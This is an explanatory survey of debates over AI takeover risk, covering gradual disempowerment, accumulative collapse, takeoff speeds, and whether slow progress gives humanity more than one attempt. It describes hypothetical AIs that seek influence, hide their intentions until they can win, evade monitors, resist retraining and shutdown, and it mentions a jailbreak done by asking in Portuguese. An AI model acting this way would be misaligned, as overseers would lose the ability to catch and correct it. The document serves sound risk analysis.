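People would correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. Christiano expects this to stop working when society becomes too complicated for people to understand unaided. They would then need AI to design the corrections, and would have to train that AI on something they could measure. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

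The other way to fail, "going out with a bang", begins with AI systems that seek influence. At first they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. A few fail badly, and people fix those failures. Christiano points out that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into a larger response. Eventually society depends on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures that leaves the AI systems in charge.

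Christiano wrote that fast progress makes these problems worse, but that he was "scared even if we have several years". He added in the comments on the essay that the slow part might look brief to an onlooker, perhaps a year or two in the late 2040s if AI were transforming the solar system by 2050. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The economy, culture and the state

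*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to society as a whole. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people completely. If AI replaces people in most roles, the systems will no longer depend on people, and people will be less able to steer them. This could happen even if every AI does what its user asks and none seeks power.

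People matter to the economy both as workers and as customers. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work instead, most of that money goes elsewhere. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that do not. Minimum wages and payroll taxes make human workers more expensive but do not apply to AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI harder to do without and speeds up the replacement.

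Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task, so people watching wages would see no warning for most of the process.

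Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because an idea needs people to believe it and pass it on. Beliefs that ruined the communities that held them therefore tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to each other's work could keep an idea in circulation without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, the volatile and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the persona had spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

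Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff the bureaucracy and serve in the army and police. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also need its citizens less and become less responsive. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, a limit on government that automated forces would remove. A government that mistreats its people too badly also risks a revolt, but AI surveillance might remove that risk by letting the state break up protests before they grow.

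Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that these systems would correct each other, with governments regulating companies and voters replacing governments. The influence one system has over another can also be harmful, as it was when tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and they now depend on its payments. Finally, companies, governments and individuals all face the incentive to adopt AI at the same time, so there may be no unaffected part of society to rescue the rest.

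None of this requires a sudden jump in ability. Speed still matters to the argument, because AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, and faster cultural change would leave people less time to build up what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness most people have learned to feel about spam. By this reasoning, slower progress would reduce the danger. Kulveit and colleagues also claim much less certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares. They call the risk substantial and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, but they believe it is currently possible to intervene. In 2024, Andrew Critch, one of the researchers they quote, estimated a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

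### Collapse through accumulated damage

A gradual process can also end abruptly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries that no longer trust each other or their own institutions fail to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society could have survived any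 one of these problems. She gives no timescale for the process and allows for partial recoveries.

The risk of an unrecoverable shock depends heavily on whether each shock leaves society weaker. Suppose society suffers a series of major shocks, and the first has a 1% chance of being unrecoverable. If that chance doubles with each new shock, the chance that at least one of the first seven is unrecoverable is 82%. If society repairs itself between shocks and the chance stays at 1%, the figure is 7%. Neither calculation includes the time between shocks, but longer gaps make the second case more likely because they leave more time for repairs. Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for self-correction to fall as damage accumulates, but she does not estimate how fast.

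Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that the modern world is far more interconnected. The COVID-19 pandemic began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is good evidence that a local failure can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered. She also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, saying that regulators could monitor them for early warnings. If they can, they would have a better chance of stopping a catastrophe that builds slowly.

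### Would people notice a slow loss and correct it?

The main published objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would resist it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat the public as passive. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the American screenwriters' campaign for contractual limits on its use. The next people to lose their jobs may be highly skilled professionals, who are often better placed to organise.

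Jedlička adds that AI will not spread evenly. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws and institutions, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is less likely than several different paths. He also thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could set off a political upheaval before the technology arrives. A forecast of catastrophe, in his view, can also turn out wrong because it alarms people into preventing the catastrophe.

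This is a strong objection to any forecast that treats the public as passive, but Jedlička's cases are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. The machine-breakers did not stop the spread of machines, and he acknowledges that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss corrective forces at some length, though they say little about open conflict. They claim that the usual corrections would fail because AI weakens strikes, votes and revolts, and because countries that hold back would lose ground to those that do not. Jedlička grants that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that societies that corrected themselves in the past will not necessarily do so again.

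Carl Shulman, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in the discussion of Christiano's essay. He argued that if AI systems are reliable enough that society is drifting only slowly, people can use them to build better systems and reverse most of the drift. Once people have lost the power to do that, their loss of influence soon becomes almost total. Shulman therefore expects either recovery or near-total loss rather than a long decline. If he is right, the outcome depends mainly on whether people still have AI they can trust when they notice they are losing influence.

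In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Christiano argued that noticing the change might not be enough to reverse it. Once people have delegated most activity to a collective system much more powerful than they are, they have no good alternative to it, and it could stop them from switching it off. AI systems would be doing almost all the work in such a world, and they would not want the change reversed.

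Research on older automation gives some support to the idea that people become worse at correcting machines. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) summarises several studies. Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that people who supervised an automated task were slower to detect errors and step in than people who did the task by hand. In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, participants with an imperfect decision aid did worse than those with none. More recently, Sharma and colleagues found patterns in conversations with the AI model Claude that undermined users' autonomy, and the potential for this appeared to be growing. These findings concern individuals, though, and a society can respond by requiring training, manual practice or independent checks.

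### How unlikely a correction would have to be

A 95% forecast with a 30% chance of a fast loop requires catastrophe to be about 93% likely in the slow case, which leaves 7% for all the ways people might correct the course in time. The chance of a successful correction can then be no more than about 1 in 40 each year if the process takes three years, or about 1 in 400 if it takes thirty.

The accumulation argument is a reason to expect the chance of correction to fall as people lose influence. Suppose the chance is 5% in the first year and drops by a fifth each year after that. People then have a 20% chance of correcting the course within ten years, and only a 22% chance of ever doing so. Twenty more years would hardly help, because by then people would have lost almost all their means of correction.

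But people lose those means because AI replaces them, so slower AI progress should also slow the loss. If AI takes three times as long to spread, the chance of correction might start at the same 5% a year but fall by a fifth only every three years. The chance that people ever succeed would then rise from 22% to 53%. Slower progress would fail to help only if efforts at correction slowed equally, for example because people acted only in response to visible damage. Competition between companies and countries might cause this if nobody wants to pay for precautions before the harm is obvious. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect such pressure, but no evidence that it would defeat nearly every attempt at correction for decades, and they do not claim that it would.

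Yudkowsky and Soares need a narrower premise, because a treaty that stopped anyone from building superintelligence would not count against their forecast. They think such a treaty is feasible, since no leader wants to die. But they have to rule out the possibility that people who took decades to build superintelligence would learn to build it safely along the way. They argue that the problem is difficult, that there is no second try, and that one reckless group could undo the caution of all the others. Harms imagines Yudkowsky replying that today's safety research is insufficient rather than irrelevant, and that people can work for a long time on a problem that is too hard for them without getting close to a solution.

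That is possible, and some problems have resisted centuries of work. But the book's evidence for the difficulty is mostly about current methods. Developers train systems they do not understand, and those systems sometimes behave in ways nobody intended. This is strong evidence about a superintelligence built with those methods next year, but much weaker evidence about one built thirty years from now.

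## The view that confidence requires a fast loop or a sudden jump

Collier says she worries seriously about superintelligence, but she thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too sure of the outcome. If AI advances without a sudden jump, people can study systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and she doesn't see how anyone could be certain that everything they learn will be useless against the dangerous ones. She thinks anyone nearly certain of extinction must expect a jump, and should give evidence for it.

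### Collier's objection and her correction

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to fail its one chance at making superintelligence safe, because people rarely solve a hard technical problem when they cannot learn from their mistakes. Collier argues that this assumes today's AI is so different from a superintelligence that studying it teaches nothing. She writes that most people who work on AI safety reject this premise, which is why they do the work. Whether gradual progress would allow several attempts is also disputed, but she complains that the book hardly argues for a sudden jump, with only two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction.

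She adds that Yudkowsky has been wrong about speed before. He predicted that AI would pass from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but by 2025 it had already spent much longer in that range than he expected. This counts against his forecast of pace more than it counts against a later jump.

Collier later accepted Harms's point that the takeover in the book needs no intelligence explosion. Her earlier drafts had tried to separate an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and from a discontinuity, but she published the most extreme version of her argument, which she then withdrew. She still holds that the book's argument needs a radical discontinuity between the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can, and the systems before it. She also said that readers had misunderstood her view of gradual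 progress. She thinks it gives people a real chance of being fine, not that they definitely will be. She would have agreed with the book if it had argued only that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone.

The correction makes her objection easier to defend because she does not have to show that gradual progress is safe or even that survival is likely.

Much of the argument that followed was about Sable, the AI in the book's story. Collier saw a discontinuity in Sable's overnight run, when it plans its escape and starts thinking in a way that its overseers cannot read. Defenders of the book replied that AI models in the story had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024. Sable succeeds where the earlier models failed because of three engineering advances, which is about the number that separates one generation of real models from the next.

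Collier replied that if Sable only does more of what earlier models did, what engineers learned by catching those models should help them contain it. If those lessons are useless, Collier argued, something important has changed suddenly, even if a graph of ability is smooth.

A safeguard can fail without such a jump, though. Yudkowsky and Soares describe companies that trained chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for drug recipes. In 2024, asking in Portuguese still helped users get around the training. An alarm that detects a dangerous plan in familiar terms could likewise miss the same plan once the AI thinks in different terms. Such examples make it likely that some safeguards will fail as AI gradually improves. They do not show that all safeguards will fail, because companies can notice and close gaps, and Collier points out that many methods of supervision have worked.

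She also doubts that any level of intelligence is enough by itself to take over the world, because success would depend on how people and other AI systems responded, and on physical work that thinking cannot replace. The biologists she asked were extremely sceptical that an AI could do the bioengineering in such stories without many slow experiments. One defender of the book then agreed with her that it does not prove that extinction is certain. He thinks it is easy to predict what a superintelligence with the wrong goals would do, but hard to predict how good people will be at giving AI the right goals by the time someone builds a superintelligence.

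### Why every effort would have to fail

MacAskill describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and has put his own estimate at 1–10%. He recommends trying many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to speed up AI research a great deal and calls that the key challenge, so his doubts about extremely high risk do not depend on slow AI progress.

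He asks how anyone who thinks today's safety research is insufficient can be confident that all future work will be insufficient too. That work would include research by AI systems close to human ability, done in extra time that people might gain by keeping such systems under control or making deals with them.

It is hard to be confident that a catastrophe will happen if people have several chances to prevent it. Suppose they make five efforts, each with an independent 10% chance of being enough. The chance that at least one works is 41%. For a 95% chance of catastrophe, each effort could have only about a 1% chance of working. But if there is a 95% chance that a single obstacle would defeat every effort, the chance of catastrophe is at least 95%, however many efforts people make.

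A forecast of catastrophe can therefore be near-certain only if each effort to prevent it is hopeless or the efforts share a common cause of failure. A sudden jump would be such a cause, because it could make everything people had learned from weaker systems out of date at once. So would a very fast loop, since no effort could finish in time. In his reply to MacAskill, Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposes a cause that involves neither, which is that developers patch the misbehaviour they see without understanding what produces it. He thinks slower progress would help no more than having ten years instead of one would have helped alchemists turn lead into gold.

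The alchemists needed nuclear physics to make gold, and more time at the furnace would not have led them to it. If making AI safe is a similar problem, a confident forecast needs neither a sudden jump nor a fast loop, and Collier's requirement is too strict. But the comparison is not evidence that the problems are similar. Researchers with decades to work might also develop the missing theory, as physicists eventually did.

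Many people who know the subject accept the danger but doubt that catastrophe is nearly certain. *i enjoyed most of iabied*, another review, recommends the book to general readers and calls its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case. But the reviewer is not persuaded of the book's thesis, because it leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered.

### Slow adoption as a reason for doubt

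Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect much slower change than MacAskill does. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies despite their enormous effects. They describe today's AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommend treating it that way.

The prediction relies on the delay between an invention and its economic effects. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that companies first have to build products around a new ability, change how they work and deal with regulation. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they add that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden impacts. According to a summary in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholars' reviews, they conclude that laws to prevent an AGI catastrophe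 would be premature because lawmakers would be aiming at the wrong targets.

This argument depends on pace far more than Collier's or MacAskill's does, and it applies better to jobs and economic growth than to danger. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Their answer to misuse therefore depends on a different claim, that defenders can keep up with attackers if society invests in resilience.

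An AI that tried to seize power would be in the attacker's position. The company that built it could also put it to work on AI research straight away, without persuading any customers. Slow adoption would be a much better defence against gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence only as fast as AI takes over their roles.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI would spread quickly once it existed and that its progress faces no strict speed limits. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years.

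### How much earlier arguments relied on speed

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion gave no timescale. Speed became central in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the future of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's history of the dispute, Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades through a series of inventions, as in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought that human-like AI would become superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

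Yudkowsky argued in that period that the fast rise would put a single AI ahead of all humanity before anyone could respond. Collier writes that the rise also explained why the AI would have the wrong goals, because it would warp whatever values the AI's makers had given it. Harms instead remembers the problem as nobody knowing how to write the right values into a machine, or how to write a process that would find them. If Harms is right, Yudkowsky used speed to explain why people would lose to the AI, but not why its goals would conflict with theirs.

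In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to AI Impacts, his slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 Christiano instead defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever had, and it could be over within a few years, which would make it moderate by Bostrom's definition.

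The definition can also misclassify a steady process. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on the economy until just before transforming it. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. World output then rises by about 16% over the first two years, by 80% in the third year and more than fivefold in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, and output grows by only 26% in the four years before that. Christiano's definition classifies this as a fast takeoff, although AI grows at the same rate throughout.

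People cared about these classes mainly because they called for different preparations. In a slow takeoff, Astral Codex Ten explains, the danger becomes obvious before it is extreme, and people have time to test slightly weaker systems and involve governments. Competition among many companies and countries decides the outcome. In a fast takeoff there is little warning, so every safety method has to be ready in advance, but whoever has the first such AI controls the process. The same history ends with a commenter who finds a slow takeoff potentially more frightening, because surprising changes during it could ruin any careful plan.

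### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this definition at length. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful and gradually speed up its own development. Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds.

Yudkowsky thought that ability itself might jump, as it had between chimpanzees and people, and that even a smooth rise in ability could have sudden effects. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't, but an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to lie low for a year. Its ability would rise smoothly during that year,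 but people would see no sign of danger before the catastrophe.

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left large and easy improvements unmade. AI companies look for usefulness directly, so they would find such improvements early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales leap when it finally sets one up, but only because it had made a mistake that most companies would avoid. Christiano also argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done the same in a month, and would have finished first.

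His reply weakens the chimpanzee example, but it does not address concealment. A company that looks for every useful improvement will still miss an ability that the AI hides. Regulation could also hide progress. Yudkowsky, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expected laws and bureaucracy to keep new AI out of most of the economy for years, but he drew the opposite conclusion. If the effects of AI lag so far behind its abilities, a lack of economic change does not show that AI is still weak.

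Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected fairly steady growth up to the point where, in Yudkowsky's forecast, everyone dies. Months later they settled on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance at the time, and said he might raise this to 50% if he lost the bet. He lost, which is good evidence that AI improved faster than he expected. It is weaker evidence of a discontinuity, because steady but rapid progress would also have won Yudkowsky the bet.

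### Did the argument ever need speed?

Four years before the book, Yudkowsky was already dismissing slow takeoff as a reason to expect survival. In the exchange with Christiano, he wrote "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." about an imagined scenario in which a group uses fairly crude AI to persuade voters in several rich countries to accept open borders and more house-building. World output doubles in four years, and only then does someone develop the AGI that ends the world.

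However, only the start of that story is slow. The end is as abrupt as in Yudkowsky's main forecast, and he wrote in the same exchange that the AI that kills everyone is one that has improved itself explosively. He was arguing that a slow start would not prevent a fast finish. The story of Sable departs further from that forecast, because Sable takes over without explosive self-improvement. So between 2021 and 2025 Yudkowsky stopped relying on explosive self-improvement in his argument, though he still thinks it fairly likely.

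Yudkowsky never needed a fast rise in AI ability to argue that superintelligence would probably be fatal, because an AI with the wrong goals and far greater ability could defeat people however long it took to develop. He did need it to argue that extinction is almost certain, because it explained why no response would come in time. Without that premise, the same confidence requires slow progress to be nearly as deadly as fast progress. Yudkowsky and Soares do make that claim, but they have to support it with the difficulty of the problem and the finality of a takeover, since evidence for an intelligence explosion no longer helps.

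### Pace, discontinuity and concentration

In the 2008 debate, the fast takeoff was also a jump, and it left one AI in charge of everything. Later writers have often kept treating speed, jumps and concentration (one project or one AI ending up far ahead of the rest) as one idea. But progress can be fast without a jump, and neither speed nor a jump has to cause concentration. If every leading company's systems double in ability each month, or someone publishes a method that triples the ability of everyone's AI in a week, nobody gets ahead. But a company that gains 5% on its rivals every year is more than eleven times as capable as they are after fifty years, without ever having a fast month or a jump.

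Christiano's picture of gradual progress shows how fast a continuous process can become. He suggested that AI might double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, research is 32 times as fast after about 23 months. The next five doublings take about three weeks and make it 1,024 times as fast. Physical limits would eventually stop the series, but until then every doubling follows the same rule, so anyone who had measured the first few could predict the rest.

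*AI 2027* describes this kind of acceleration. Collier cites it as an example of gradual change, because several competing AIs become more capable and more power-seeking over a period of years and people have plenty of chances to catch them. Harms replies that *AI 2027* extends a predictable trend and arrives at an intelligence explosion that kills everyone, so continuous progress need not be slow. He is right, and Collier's corrected argument allows for this. She answers that people in the scenario fail for plausible human reasons, such as poor decisions under pressure, and that they could have succeeded. Such a scenario supports the claim that there is a serious risk of extinction, but not that extinction is nearly certain.

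The critics need different things to be true:

| Critic | Does progress have to be slow? | Does it have to be free of large jumps? | Does power have to stay spread out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier | No, it can be "relatively fast" | Yes, or lessons from earlier systems may not apply | Partly, because her doubts about a takeover depend on others being able to resist |
| MacAskill | No, though he wants to slow an intelligence explosion | Mostly, because he expects near-human AI to help make its successors safe | No, he treats concentrated power as a separate danger |
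| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, at least in how quickly people adopt AI | Yes, they deny that any threshold brings sudden impacts | Yes, because they rely on defences throughout society |

Measurements showing that AI improves quickly would therefore weaken the position of Narayanan and Kapoor much more than that of Collier or MacAskill. But even Collier can accept only so much speed. Suppose a company tests its most capable AI every twelve weeks. If ability doubles once a year, each test examines a system about 17% more capable than the last, and the previous results are probably still a good guide. If ability doubles every two weeks, each test examines a system 64 times as capable. Both curves are equally smooth, but the people running the tests would see the faster one as a series of jumps.

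## Whether slow progress gives more than one try

In a reply to Harms, Clara Collier wrote that the "real crux" of the dispute was probably whether gradual progress gives people more than one shot at making superintelligence safe. She had argued in her review that it does, even if progress is relatively fast. Harms thinks people would get exactly one shot, even if progress took decades.

Harms and Collier are partly counting different things. Harms counts attempts to control an AI that could take over the world, where a failure would leave nobody able to try again. Collier also counts attempts to control the increasingly capable systems that come before it. Both counts can be right, so the dispute is about how much of what people learn from the earlier systems will still apply to the dangerous one.

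### A test that people can fail only once

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the one-try argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page of their book's online supplement. "Before" is the period in which no AI can kill everyone or resist correction. "After" begins when an AI, or a group of AIs, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to make an AI safe during Before, the only period in which they can learn from mistakes, and its good behaviour then has to last into After.

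An AI has different options before and after it becomes able to overpower people. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. To test whether he would abuse his power, people could first make him the mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching, and that they could still beat him up and deny him the job. Even thirty years of good behaviour in the town would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army, because he would still not have had one.

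More time can help, depending on how well an AI hides its intentions. Suppose a company thinks an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be biding its time. If it is biding its time, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving itself away in each test. Such an AI would pass 1,000 tests in a row about 37% of the time, so a perfect record raises the chance that the AI is trustworthy only from 50% to 73%. With 10,000 tests, the company would almost certainly catch an AI that was biding its time. But if the AI never slips until it can win, the company can't distinguish it from a trustworthy one, however many tests it runs.

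Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it could defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that sees a real opportunity. For example, an AI that has built a weapon and understands it in detail is in a different position from one that has only heard about a weapon from its operators.

Another approach is to read the AI's mind and use a good enough theory of cognition to try to predict what it would think if it really had the chance to take over. But its mind is likely to change a great deal on the way to superintelligence, and it may build successors that work differently inside. To apply lessons from the old mind to the new one, researchers would need a theory of how minds change, and they could not fully test that theory before an AI had a real chance to take over.

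Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's mechanics to show how a well-tested theory can fail under new conditions. The theory made accurate predictions in many areas, yet it would give wrong answers for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The warnings were slight, such as a small error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. If aliens had offered Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, and destruction for failing, scientists who knew only Newton's theory would have had plenty of evidence that they were ready.

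The example shows that a long record of success can mislead, but not how often it does. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that engineers who thoroughly understand their work occasionally succeed on the first try under conditions they could not test. They think AI researchers clearly lack that understanding.

### Why one try is not enough for near-certainty

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms compares superintelligence to a killer asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help, but they still get only one attempt because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms uses the comparison to answer Collier's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares treat today's safety research as irrelevant, since research can be useful and still insufficient.

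Harms agrees that a long, slow period with weaker AI would help, as long as it did not give people a false sense of security. People could learn something even from a weak AI that tried to take over and failed. But that would be a related and probably easier problem, and they would still have no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed.

All this establishes that people could not recover from a failure, but not how likely they are to fail. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, people would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, compared with 50% in a single attempt. With only one try, catastrophe is at least 95% likely only if that try has no more than a 5% chance of success.

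Asteroids are also easier to practise on than AIs. In 2022 NASA crashed a probe into a small, harmless asteroid and changed its path around a larger one. The lessons should apply to a dangerous asteroid, because asteroids don't react to being watched, whereas an AI might behave better when it is. Harms points out that an AI that is clearly too weak to take over has no reason to plan to do so. The first AI to put serious effort into scheming (hiding its aims while working against its makers) might therefore be the first one that could succeed.

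Harms isn't sure that this would happen, and says the one-try argument doesn't depend on it. That is true of the claim that people get one try, but the claim that they will almost certainly fail does depend on something like it. If the first dangerous AI resembled its predecessors in every way that mattered, the methods that had controlled them would probably control it too.

People might also have to pass the test more than once, because each more capable AI could bring new dangers. With a 95% chance of passing each test, they would have only about a 60% chance of passing all ten if there were ten, unless the first safe superintelligence helped them with the rest.

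### How strong an AI has to be to win

Harms describes the "It" in the book's title as a superintelligence with the wrong goals that is capable of taking over the world. Collier objects that this description hides the assumption that every superintelligence with the wrong goals could do so, which she doubts. She calls taking over the world a "two-place function" because it depends on both the AI and its defenders. She expects a very wide range of ability in which AI exceeds human experts but cannot defeat humanity by itself.

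The faster AI improves, the less time people would have between AI matching a human expert and AI being able to win. As a simplification, suppose that ability can be measured on a single scale and that an AI needs 64 times the ability of a human expert to win, which is six doublings. If ability doubles every year, people have six years, but if it doubles every two weeks, they have twelve weeks. Better defences would lengthen the period. If AI ability doubles every year while the level needed to win rises by 50% a year, AI takes about fourteen and a half years to reach it.

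Slow progress gives people more than one try only if the systems built along the way reveal what is wrong with them. An AI might be able to hide bad intentions long before it could act on them successfully. Every system between those two levels would then look safe, and people would have to rely on lessons from weaker systems that could not yet hide anything. If AI learned to hide its intentions only shortly before it could succeed, people would see many clumsy attempts first.

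Collier isn't convinced that superhuman technical skill, long-term planning and the pursuit of power will develop together. If she is right, some systems may well seek power before they can plan well enough to conceal it. She also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares make failure sound inevitable by calling an AI's capabilities "deep" and the methods for controlling it "shallow tricks", which she describes as "just a decision about how to use adjectives". In her view, whether a safeguard holds depends on the particular safeguard and AI.

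A wide range would make near-certainty much harder to defend, but Collier's evidence for a wide range comes mainly from the difficulty of particular routes to power, such as bioengineering. The range would be narrower for an AI that already ran laboratories, factories and power stations on people's behalf. Slow progress could make this more likely by giving people more time to hand over such work before AI became dangerous.

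### Superintelligence in a changed world

In his review *i enjoyed most of iabied*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says he thinks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* switches between two claims. The first, to which he is quite sympathetic, is that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with techniques like today's. The second is that everyone would die if someone built it with any techniques at all.

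Yudkowsky and Soares can get from the first claim to the second by assuming either that superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's or that any changes before then will not affect the outcome. Since they do not commit to a date, Shlegeris concludes that they rely on the second assumption, and says the book offers almost no argument for it.

Shlegeris expects the changes before superintelligence to matter. People may have used powerful AI for a long time by then, and researchers would be much more used to seeing their systems take unintended actions with noticeably bad consequences. He thinks this would give them many opportunities to reduce the risk. His beliefs about pace affected his own confidence in catastrophe. He used to argue for the book's conclusion by assuming that the world would barely change, and he stopped soon after he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds.

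But he considers it "pretty unclear" whether people will survive, and many of his reasons for hope require every company with a dangerous model to carry out its safety measures competently. He also thinks the book's arguments are much stronger for a vastly superhuman AI than for one that only just counts as superintelligent. The first AI that people have to control may be of the weaker kind, and it might help them with the next.

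In a comment on the review, Aaron Scher compares Shlegeris's hope to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, with AI doing much of the work. Scher says this looks very crazy at first and only moderately crazy after some thought. The plan works only if AI speeds up safety research more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. If it speeds up both equally, safety research is no more likely to be ready in time.

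### What has to carry over

Two probabilities make the disagreement more precise. Let *q* be the chance that, by the time an AI could take over, developers have a method that works on the strongest AI they can safely test. Let *s* be the chance that such a method, if they have one, also works on the first AI that could take over. If people can survive that AI only with a working method, their chance of surviving it is *q* × *s*.

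Slow progress should raise *q* because it gives developers more time to find a method. The table shows how large *s* would have to be if *q* reached 80%.

| Chance of catastrophe in the forecast | *q* × *s* | *s*, if *q* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | About 6% |
| 50% | 50% | About 63% |
| 10% | 90% | Impossible, because it would have to exceed 100% |

If *q* is 80%, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that a method that works on the strongest testable AI would nearly always fail on the first dangerous one, even if the two differed only slightly in ability. Bob's case makes it plausible that *s* is well below 100%, but some people behave as well in high office as they did in low office. Yudkowsky and Soares could instead argue that *q* will stay low however long developers have, which is why they compare developers to alchemists.

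Collier's view that people might be fine requires much less. If *s* were 30% and *q* 80%, catastrophe would be 76% likely, which is terrible but consistent with her view. Anyone calling superintelligence safe on these grounds has to show that both numbers are close to 100%.

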